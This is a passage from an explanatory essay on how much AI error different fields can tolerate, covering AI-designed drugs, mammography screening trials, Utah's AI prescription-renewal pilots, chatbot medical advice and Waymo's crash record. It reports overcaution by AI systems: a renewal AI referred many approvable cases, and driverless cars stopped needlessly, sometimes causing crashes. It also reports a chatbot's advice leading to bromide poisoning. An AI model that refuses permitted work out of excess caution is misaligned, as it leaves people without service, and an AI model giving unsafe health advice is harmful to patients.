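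Checks are especially slow in drug development. After tests in cells and animals, a drug goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests whether it works in a larger group. The whole process often takes about ten years.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) reports that 80% to 90% of molecules from AI-focused companies succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry's historical average. In phase 2 about 40% succeeded, which is roughly average, though only about ten molecules had got that far. One explanation is that AI has become good at selecting for properties that a laboratory can measure quickly, such as whether a molecule dissolves or poisons cells. Only trials in patients can show whether blocking a particular protein will help with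 a disease.

The most encouraging result is for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a phase 2 trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. With fewer than 20 patients in each group, the trial was too small to show that the drug works.

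Recursion, another company that relies heavily on AI, had the opposite experience with a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. Early trial results in 2024 looked promising on brain scans, but longer follow-up didn't confirm them, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

All of this evidence is about old AI. The software that produced rentosertib is from around 2020, and a molecule designed by one of today's models would normally finish its trials in the 2030s. The clinical record therefore can't show how good AI is at designing drugs now, whereas a mathematician can find out within an afternoon whether a new model is better at proofs.

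### Robots can speed up some of the checks

Automated laboratories are meant to shorten the wait by having robots run experiments that software chooses. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described one in California, the A-Lab, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Its robots mixed and heated powders, X-rayed the results and tried new recipes when one failed. The team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

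Other chemists then re-examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had found no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds whose atoms are arranged less neatly than the software had predicted. The robots had done the chemistry, but the software that checked the results had wrongly passed many of them. Lean avoids this problem when it checks proofs because it doesn't have to interpret noisy measurements.

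Automation works better when the measurement is simple. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the model designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and the company Ginkgo Bioworks tested them in its robotic laboratory. After some 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein was about 40% below the previous best. The protein glows, so an instrument can measure how much each mixture makes, and a bad mixture wastes only a drop of liquid. Most of the mixtures could therefore fail without doing any harm, much like failed attempts to prove a lemma.

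### Less able, or waiting for experiments?

AI may have progressed more slowly in laboratory science than in mathematics because it is worse at the work, or because it can do the work but is held up by slow experiments. Faster laboratories would bring quick gains from existing models if experiments are the obstacle, but would mostly mean testing bad ideas sooner if AI is less able.

The protein experiment supports the view that waiting for results slows AI in laboratory science, since a model that was already public did well once a laboratory could return results quickly. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, supports it too. It learned from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over decades, so its developers had known answers to check its predictions against. Its success suggests that biology is not too hard for AI when the experiments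 are already done.

The phase 2 results, however, suggest that AI is not much better than people at choosing which proteins to target, because its drugs worked in patients no more often than average. Slow experiments make AI less useful, and they also partly explain this weakness. The US approves only about 50 new drugs a year, and each trial reveals little more than whether one molecule helped with one disease. Developers can score millions of proofs in the time one trial takes, so they have much less data to train AI on drug discovery than on mathematics.

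Scientists could compare AI and expert hypotheses fairly by testing 100 of each in the same laboratory, without revealing which is which, and counting how many of each hold up. If the AI's hypotheses did as well, the backlog that Codreanu and colleagues found would consist of good ideas waiting to be tested, and laboratory work would be the main obstacle. If they did much worse, scientists would be right to leave most of them untested.

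Faster laboratories would help some sciences much more than others. A robot can test thousands of protein mixtures overnight because the chemistry takes only hours. The trial of the drug rentosertib had to follow patients for 12 weeks, and a treatment for a disease that develops over ten years may need a trial that lasts nearly as long.

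## Which medical tasks can absorb AI errors?

Some of a doctor's tasks absorb AI errors much better than others. Unreliable AI can be risky in medicine because mistakes may go unnoticed when a disease progresses slowly. A medicine that no longer suits a patient may do no visible harm for months, and an overlooked tumour can take years to cause symptoms. The table rates six tasks, counting both harm to patients and costs to the clinic.

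| Task | Checking an output | Undoing an error | Value of a success | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up a visit | Cheap: the doctor was in the room | Easy until someone acts on the note | Low: minutes saved | High |
| Reading screening scans | Weeks for a false alarm, up to two years for a missed cancer | Partial | High, for the few who have cancer | Middling, if a radiologist also reads |
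| Renewing a prescription | Needs recent tests and history | Depends on the drug | Moderate | High for skin creams, low for blood thinners |
| Giving advice by chatbot | Hard for the patient | Easy if the advice is to see a doctor, hard if it is to wait | High where there is no doctor | Low to middling |
| Diagnosing an illness | Slow: more tests, or the course of the disease | Harder with every delay | High | Low without review |
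| Choosing a treatment | Slow, and patients vary | Often poor | High | Low without review |

### Writing up the visit

AI note-writing tools, often called ambient scribes, listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note for the patient's record. The doctor then corrects the draft and signs it.

The drafts contain mistakes fairly often. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 450 AI-written notes sentence by sentence. About 1.5% of the sentences contained something invented, or roughly two inventions for every five notes, and the clinicians judged 44% of the inventions serious. The notes also left out about 3.5% of the sentences in the transcripts. These figures are averages over several experimental versions of the software, some of which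 made fewer errors than others.

A doctor who has just seen the patient is close to an ideal checker. An invented allergy stands out to someone who knows nobody mentioned allergies. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong, so the doctor has to remember what is missing.

The need to read every note also limits the time saved. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to neither, for two months in late 2024. Doctors with Nabla's scribe spent 9.5% less time on notes than doctors without one. The saving with Microsoft's scribe was 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits, so the saving on an assisted visit was probably larger, and newer scribes may do better. Doctors "occasionally" noticed clinically significant mistakes.

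### Why a missed disease is so hard to notice

Clinics correct a false alarm in breast screening within weeks, when they call the woman back and further tests find nothing. In the meantime she worries and perhaps has an unnecessary biopsy. When a reading misses a cancer, the clinic tells the woman that her result is normal. She feels healthy, so nobody has a reason to look again until she finds a lump or the next screening shows the tumour.

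An *interval cancer* is one that appears between two screenings. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, reviewed the earlier scans of 429 Swedish women with such cancers. Two experienced radiologists sorted the scans into those that had shown nothing, those with minimal signs and those where the first readers had missed a visible cancer. They could do this only because the women had since fallen ill. On the day of screening, an AI system that misses cancers therefore looks the same as one that correctly clears healthy women.

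Overall accuracy isn't a useful guide either. Screening finds cancer in about six women per thousand, so software that cleared every scan without analyzing it would be more than 99% accurate.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,915 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard reading by two radiologists (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

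In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how one radiologist read the scans with low and intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions about the scans.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
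| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The AI group had a 12% lower rate of interval cancers, but the difference is not statistically significant. With counts this small, chance alone often produces a gap of 11 cases. The trial aimed to show that AI support is no worse than two radiologists, and it did. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, which is based on even fewer cases.

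The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% probably overstates the benefit to patients. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the two years after screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at the next screening or, in some women, never caused trouble. Finding a cancer early can still spare a woman harsher treatment, and ecancer reports that the AI group had fewer aggressive and advanced cancers in those two years. The next round of screening would show how much of the gain is real.

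In interim results, AI also cut the number of readings by 44%, from about two per scan to just over one. The saving came almost entirely from second readings, because a radiologist still looked at every scan.

This design makes the task much more tolerant of AI errors. Suppose the software wrongly gives ten cancers a low score, and a radiologist working alone would find seven of them. Three cancers would then be missed, whereas all ten would be missed if nobody read low-scoring scans. The trial is therefore good evidence for dropping the second reader on most scans, but it can't show what would happen without the first one. The remaining radiologist may also rely too much on the software's score, a risk that *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* discusses.

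Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and added AI as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader* reports that three readers did better than two. That arrangement can tolerate the AI missing even more cancers, but it doesn't save radiologists' time.

As with AI-designed drugs, this evidence is about old AI. The trial tested version 1.7.0 of the software, and the results came out three years after the last woman joined.

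### Why hospitals still need radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, urged hospitals to stop training radiologists. He thought AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have now passed, and US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, according to Deena Mousa's article that year in the magazine Works in Progress. Radiologists' average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. European screening programmes are short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

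Hinton was closer to the truth about what AI can do. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with human readers on 115,973 past cases from five screening services. The AI found 9.33 cancers per thousand women and would have recalled 6.5% of women, while the first human reader found 7.54 per thousand and recalled 5.5%. The AI's extra recalls would have found one more cancer for every five or six women recalled, slightly better than the human reader's rate of one in seven.

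Several explanations for radiologists' continued employment are plausible. Rising demand explains why their number hasn't fallen. For example, guidelines now recommend screening for more age groups, so programmes have more scans to read. Radiologists also do much besides reading scans. Mousa estimates that they spend little more than a third of their working time on reading, so AI that halved that time would free less than a fifth of their day.

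Reliability, rules and liability, rather than demand, help explain why a person still reads nearly every scan. Software that does well at one hospital can do worse at another with different machines and patients. Many programmes require two human readers, and Mousa reports that some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Explanations based on error tolerance and on licensing both predict that AI will assist radiologists long before it replaces them, so evidence from radiology can't distinguish between them.

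### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is a better test because it has waived part of its licensing law. US law limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but the state can waive its own rules while a company tries out a new technology. Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI service called Doctronic handle renewals of about 190 medicines for $4 each. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the AI asks patients about their health, confirms the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

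The plan removes doctors in stages. They review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 soon after. Then they would check only random samples (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). But *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in November a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. In the best-known case of AI prescribing, the AI was therefore still only assisting practitioners ten months after its launch.

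Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two doctors approved in 97% of cases.

The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because only cases that the first doctor doubted got a second opinion, which could raise the rate but never lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the doctor would both miss it. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does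 not see."

Later figures are less reassuring. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both doctors disagreed with the AI. If the AI completed all 13, they make up more than 2% of its completed requests. Doctronic has reported no adverse events, but doctors were there to stop bad renewals, so this record reflects the AI and its reviewers together. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

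The AI was also often too cautious. Doctors thought 31% of the cases it passed to them could have been approved. Reviewing an unnecessary referral takes a doctor a few minutes, whereas a wrong renewal could put a patient in hospital, so it makes sense to accept many unnecessary referrals to avoid one wrong renewal. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more.

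The first stage is too small to rule out rare errors. Even if doctors found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

### How tolerance depends on the drug

Utah's choice of medicines closely matches what error tolerance would predict. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. In May the office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. For blood thinners such as apixaban, it wanted the AI to ask about bleeding before every renewal and a doctor to see the patient after about 90 days.

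The memorandum argues that access to full medical records would add little safety, because the state has already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. But its own safeguards weaken this argument, since it asks for current lab values before renewals of blood thinners and a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of the diuretic chlorthalidone. Nonalgorithmic points out that the drugs eligible for renewal also include levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine whose safe use depends on blood tests.

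In April, the state's medical licensing board asked for the programme to be suspended. It warned that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Like a missed cancer, this error causes no event that anyone would notice. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). That answers the board's concern about the first stage but not about the later ones.

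A newer Utah pilot lets AI start a treatment rather than renew one a doctor chose, but the task tolerates more error. From October, an app by Nolla Health can examine photographs of a patient's face and prescribe acne treatment. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reports that doctors will check the first 100 prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% of the total each month. The AI can choose from only eight treatments, all applied to the skin, and the company's chief executive expects nothing worse than local irritation or dryness. A patient who sees irritation can stop using the treatment.

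Utah requires 100 advance reviews before the acne AI can act before a review, and 250 for each group of Doctronic's medicines. This is roughly what the tolerance hypothesis predicts when a regulator decides, rather than a fixed licensing rule. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that the state has also approved a Legion Health service that renews some psychiatric drugs. That approval is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a change of mood is easier to overlook than a rash, and the state's own memorandum notes that a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder matters for a patient on common antidepressants.

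### Who pays for a mistake

Liability limits change how many errors a company can afford. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Suppose a company earns $4 per prescription renewal and a wrong renewal does $10,000 of harm. If the company pays for all the harm, it breaks even at one such error in about 2,500 renewals. If it pays only $200, it breaks even at one in about 50. The cap makes a much less reliable AI profitable without reducing the harm each error does to the patient.

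In May, the state proposed removing these clauses for renewals, but researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine at the end of August still described a cap on damages and compulsory arbitration. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and its own doctor will be listed as the prescriber even when the AI decides alone, according to Drug Topics (2026). Courts have had few such claims to decide, so nobody knows how far the terms would protect the company.

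*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes provider groups lobbying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to shift more of the risk to developers, on the grounds that developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Doctors stand to benefit from this change, but the argument is sound for errors they have no practical way to notice.

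A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by a Palantir co-founder, would license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI without a person supervising each case. If a state took more than 90 days to decide, the company would automatically get a provisional licence, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa this year. The American Medical Association prefers to authorise an AI system for a particular function once there is evidence that it performs that function well. This approach fits the evidence better, since an AI that is safe enough to prescribe acne cream may not be safe enough to prescribe blood thinners.

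The FDA had authorised no AI chatbots by July, and in August it asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). States have moved faster, passing 33 new laws on AI in health care by the end of July. One reason not to treat AI as another clinician is that an AI agent can affect more people in a day than any licensed clinician, as former FDA official Joshua Sharfstein notes in Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026). A faulty rule in widely used software can harm far more patients than one doctor's mistaken habit, and it can do so before anyone complains.

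Regulators also lack a standard for how well medical AI must perform. In Tanner's report, Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be acceptable for an algorithm that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A single percentage isn't enough, because a false alarm leads to some tests and takes up a nurse's time, while a missed case can kill. A standard would need separate limits for the two errors.

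### When the alternative is no care

All of this compares AI with a doctor, but many people don't have one. Estimates of the share of US adults without a primary care provider range from about 10% to 25%, and the figure for Utah is 22%, according to the state's memorandum. The memorandum also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including costs that an AI renewal can't remove.

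A break-even calculation supports a lower standard for these patients. Suppose a correct renewal is worth $300 to a patient, a wrong one does $3,000 of harm, and the AI charges $4. The AI is worth using if it is right more than 91% of the time for someone who would otherwise go without, but more than 97% of the time for someone who could see a reliable doctor for $100. An AI that is right 95% of the time would therefore help the first patient but leave the second worse off than seeing the doctor.

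According to Utah's memorandum, covering clinicians often approve renewals with little review of recent tests, and pharmacists in most states can already issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone. A rule that AI must always see full records would hold it to a standard that people often miss. But the memorandum concedes that a pharmacist or emergency doctor sees the patient face to face, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness.

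For many people, a chatbot is already the nearest thing to a doctor, and no clinician reviews its advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. The AI models, which date from 2024, named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full description. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used their usual sources. The chatbot users often left out important details or didn't pick the right suggestion from the answers. Newer models probably ask better questions, but patients still can't check the answers. According to TechSpot, a 60-year-old man replaced his table salt with sodium bromide on ChatGPT's advice and developed a psychiatric disorder that doctors have rarely seen since the 19th century.

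The no-care argument is also weak on recoverability, because a patient without a doctor has nobody who might notice a wrong renewal six months later. The same error is therefore likely to last longer and do more harm. A cheap service also attracts people who do have a doctor. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, warns in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that patients who skip a visit lose a chance for preventive care.

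Utah's preferred compromise would require Doctronic to offer new patients a link to their medical records or a free video appointment, and to record why anyone declines both. The answers should help show how many users really have no doctor, which the state doesn't yet know.

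## How did driving become automated when its errors can kill?

A driving mistake, unlike a missed tumour, is usually obvious within seconds, but by then it may have killed somebody. A successful trip is worth only the fare. City driving therefore tolerates very little error, yet driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several US cities. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, gave 1,528,823 such rides in California in September (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

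If a ride is worth $20 and a death counts as a loss of $10 million, then by the break-even formula a car could kill someone once in 500,000 rides, or about every 2 million miles at Waymo's average ride length. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death (Zipper 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Nobody would license a taxi almost 40 times as deadly as ordinary traffic, so the minimum standard comes from human drivers' safety record.

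### How many miles would prove a car safe?

The threefold rule for testing aircraft applies to cars too. To show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than the average American driver, a driverless fleet has to cover three times 80 million miles, or 240 million, without a death. (At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a slightly lower rate, the distance is 250 million.)

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company, and had been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a Waymo was one of the vehicles in a seven-car crash in San Francisco, which NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. That September, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, and another car then hit him. A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026, when another vehicle struck a pedestrian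 and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo, which slowed but still hit them. Police said nobody was at fault (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*).

Each death raises the distance needed, even if another driver caused it, because the human rate also includes blameless drivers. The fleet needs about 380 million miles with one death, 500 million with two and 620 million with three. If Waymo's cars had only two fatal crashes in their 271 million miles, the record looks good but doesn't pass the test, because a fleet as deadly as the national average would do at least that well about a third of the time.

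A local comparison favours Waymo more. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted human drivers' crashes on ordinary streets in the cities where Waymo operated. Those drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. The chance of three or fewer would be 15%.

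With so few fatal crashes, the comparison can reverse within months. In January Zipper quoted Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, whose simple division of miles by deaths made Waymo look deadlier than the average driver, with two fatal crashes in 127 million miles. The same calculation now makes Waymo look safer, unless these sources missed fatal crashes. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. Waymo averaged 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that rate it would reach 2 billion in about eight and a half years, though its fleet is still growing.

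### Counting injuries instead of deaths

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates much sooner. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with no injury crashes could therefore pass the same test within about 800,000 miles.

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than it would expect from human drivers, or 841 fewer crashes over all the miles driven. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three where it would expect 58 from human drivers. That gap is far too large to be luck, so the main uncertainty is whether 58 is the right number to expect.

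Teoh and colleagues checked the comparison by a different method. Companies that run driverless cars must report even trivial bumps to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 64 crashes of driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles and compared them with police-reported crashes of human drivers.

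| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result is almost uninformative because it is based on only two crashes. The true crash rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

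San Francisco shows more clearly how much the comparison depends on the estimated crash rate for human drivers. Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS estimate 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone, and adds an allowance for unreported crashes. The IIHS team used police records for the whole urban area. Waymo's injury crash rate is still lower in both comparisons, by 90% and 76%, so the evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes is much stronger than the evidence for how many fewer.

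### What the comparisons leave out

Empty cars make Waymo's injury figures look better because they have fewer people to injure. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their California miles last quarter without a rider, and 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos in the IIHS study were empty. But this can't explain the lower rate of crashes of all kinds, or the 82% fall in crashes that set off an airbag, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard.

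Waymo's cars also drive mostly on slow streets. Teoh and colleagues left out freeways, but lacked the mileage data to match Waymo and human driving by speed limit or time of day. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes were on streets with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. The cars could do worse on fast roads, and this study couldn't detect it.

Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's centre for testing driverless cars, objects that a car's record spans several versions of its software. Koopman would restart the count after every major update, which is right in principle but would make it almost impossible to compare deaths, since no version is likely to drive 240 million miles before the next one replaces it. Both spoke to Zipper before IIHS published its study. The study only partly resolves Liu's complaint about the lack of independent analysis,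 because the mileage still comes from Waymo.

Some critics look for Waymo's effect on whole cities. Streetsblog NYC (2026) points out that traffic injuries in San Francisco went from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. This is weak evidence against Waymo because, in the IIHS data, its cars drove about one mile for every 4,400 that people drove in the same places. Even a perfect record would not have noticeably changed city totals.

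The comparison with professional drivers is less settled. A report by Impact NYC found that Waymo has more crashes with serious injuries or deaths per mile than New York's for-hire cars, though fewer injury crashes overall. Miller (2026) rejects the finding as wrong. Waymo's own figures include only about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, so a few cases could change the result of any such comparison. Waymo also notes that no public data give taxi crash rates at different levels of severity.

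### From demonstration to a million rides

By 2010, Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles with occasional human help. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and drove 74,000 driverless miles there that year. It reached San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and drove about 39 million miles in the three cities in 2024. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025). eWeek considered a million a week likely by early 2026, but NetChoice (2026), an industry lobby group, put the figure at just over 500,000 around the middle of that year.

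The ten years between Google's demonstration and a public driverless service are a fair measure of how far reliability can lag behind capability. People would have started using a coding agent immediately even if it needed help as often as the 2010 cars did.

### How developers made errors survivable

Much of the work in those years went into changing the setting, so that fewer mistakes could kill.

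Developers began with a trained person at the wheel, which works only if that person is watching the road. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe while its safety driver was looking at a phone, and the crash led to the end of the programme.

In simulation, engineers can repeat dangerous situations as often as they need without hurting anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver, a test no developer could have run on real streets. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, Waymo was testing its own software, and the results depend on how accurately the simulation models human behavior.

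Waymo also limits its cars to areas it has mapped in advance, and until recently it kept them off freeways. At lower speeds, a car has more time to stop, and a crash it can't avoid is less likely to kill.

Remote staff help when the software can't interpret a scene. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars in California stopped for help 161,824 times, about four times per hundred rides, or once every 200 miles. At Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes, that is roughly 7,000 requests for each injury crash. Waymo's software seems much better than most AI agents at recognising when it may fail, or at least errs heavily on the side of asking.

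Sources disagree about how much the remote staff do. Waymo says they give the car information, while Zipper writes that they occasionally take the controls. Teoh and colleagues note that the federal crash database doesn't distinguish the two. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim means little without details of this "human babysitting". The crash rates already describe the cars and their helpers together, so these details wouldn't change them, but the amount of human help affects how autonomous the cars are and how cheaply the service can grow.

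A car can also stop when its software is unsure, which an aircraft in flight can't do. This turns many potentially deadly errors into delays, though other road users bear some of the consequences. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo, 48 times from behind. When the Waymo had made a mistake, it was nearly always too much caution.

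One such mistake nearly killed people. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't cleared to use, where it stopped in a traffic lane. Two minutes later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The two passengers complained of back pain.

Stopping is worse when many cars in a fleet do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at intersections where the traffic lights were out. In April, cars from Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

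### Tesla's drivers and Cruise's single injury

Tesla put its software on the road much sooner by keeping a person responsible for every car. Millions of Teslas can steer and brake themselves while their owners supervise, unpaid. The company gets driving data from all of these cars.

Relying on the owner to supervise is risky because they may have only a second to notice an error after hours without one. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars because NHTSA had concluded that the controls meant to keep drivers attentive might not be enough. Supervising also takes as long as driving, so it makes a journey easier but saves no labour. A taxi company saves the driver's wage only if nobody has to watch the road, which is why Waymo needed much higher reliability and Tesla could sell its software without it.

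Tesla's robotaxi service is small, and outsiders can't judge its safety. According to Understanding AI, Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, but it blacks out nearly everything important in its crash reports, including what happened.

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was Waymo's main rival until October 2, 2023. That day, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car braked, stopped with her underneath, and then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise ended driverless operations that month, and GM closed the company in December 2024.

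Pulling over is normally the safe thing to do after a crash, but sometimes a car should stay where it is. Waymo's cars may now have the fault of staying still when they should move. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which stopped with a wheel on his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes. No simple fallback rule, such as always pulling over or always staying still, handles both cases.

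The injury alone probably didn't put Cruise out of business. California regulators fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash. The fatal Dallas crash in August 2026 began in almost the same way, but Waymo released details quickly and had its busiest month ever in California in September. One difference is that Waymo by then had a long record to weigh against a single crash.

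### Why people forgive drivers more than machines

In January 2026 a Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation five days later, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, is also investigating. On the day of the collision, US police probably recorded about 15,000 crashes by human drivers, based on the average in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state road-safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting the human record.

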